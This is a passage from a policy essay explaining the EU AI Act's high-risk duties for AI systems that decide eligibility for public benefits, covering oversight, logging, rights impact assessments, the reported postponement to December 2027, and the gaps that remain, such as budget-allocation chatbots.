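The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, check that its data are suitable and representative enough for the purpose, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must also keep logs, which would let an auditor reconstruct a decision.

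The authority using the system must also assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor how the system performs, and tell people that it is using AI in decisions about them. Before first using the system, a public body must assess which groups the system is likely to affect and how it could harm their fundamental rights. People whom a decision significantly affects can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role.

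Several of these duties address failures in the cases above. Requiring that reviewers have authority as well as training would have helped a reviewer in McDonald's position, and an assessment of affected groups might have led Jordanian officials to ask who owns an old car and why. But the duties include no general obligation to publish exclusion errors, and a government could comply with them and still choose a poor objective.

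The EU had planned to apply these rules from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for benefit systems to December 2, 2027. In the meantime, European data protection law still restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and seriously affect people.

The high-risk category for benefits concerns decisions about individual people's eligibility, so it probably would not cover a European ministry that used a chatbot to divide a national budget or choose which hospital contracts to end. Those decisions can take help away from many more people at once, and none of them would receive a refusal they could appeal. A public body that wants stronger protection could write rules requiring staff to keep every prompt that influences spending and to regularly publish how many eligible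 people each system has missed.
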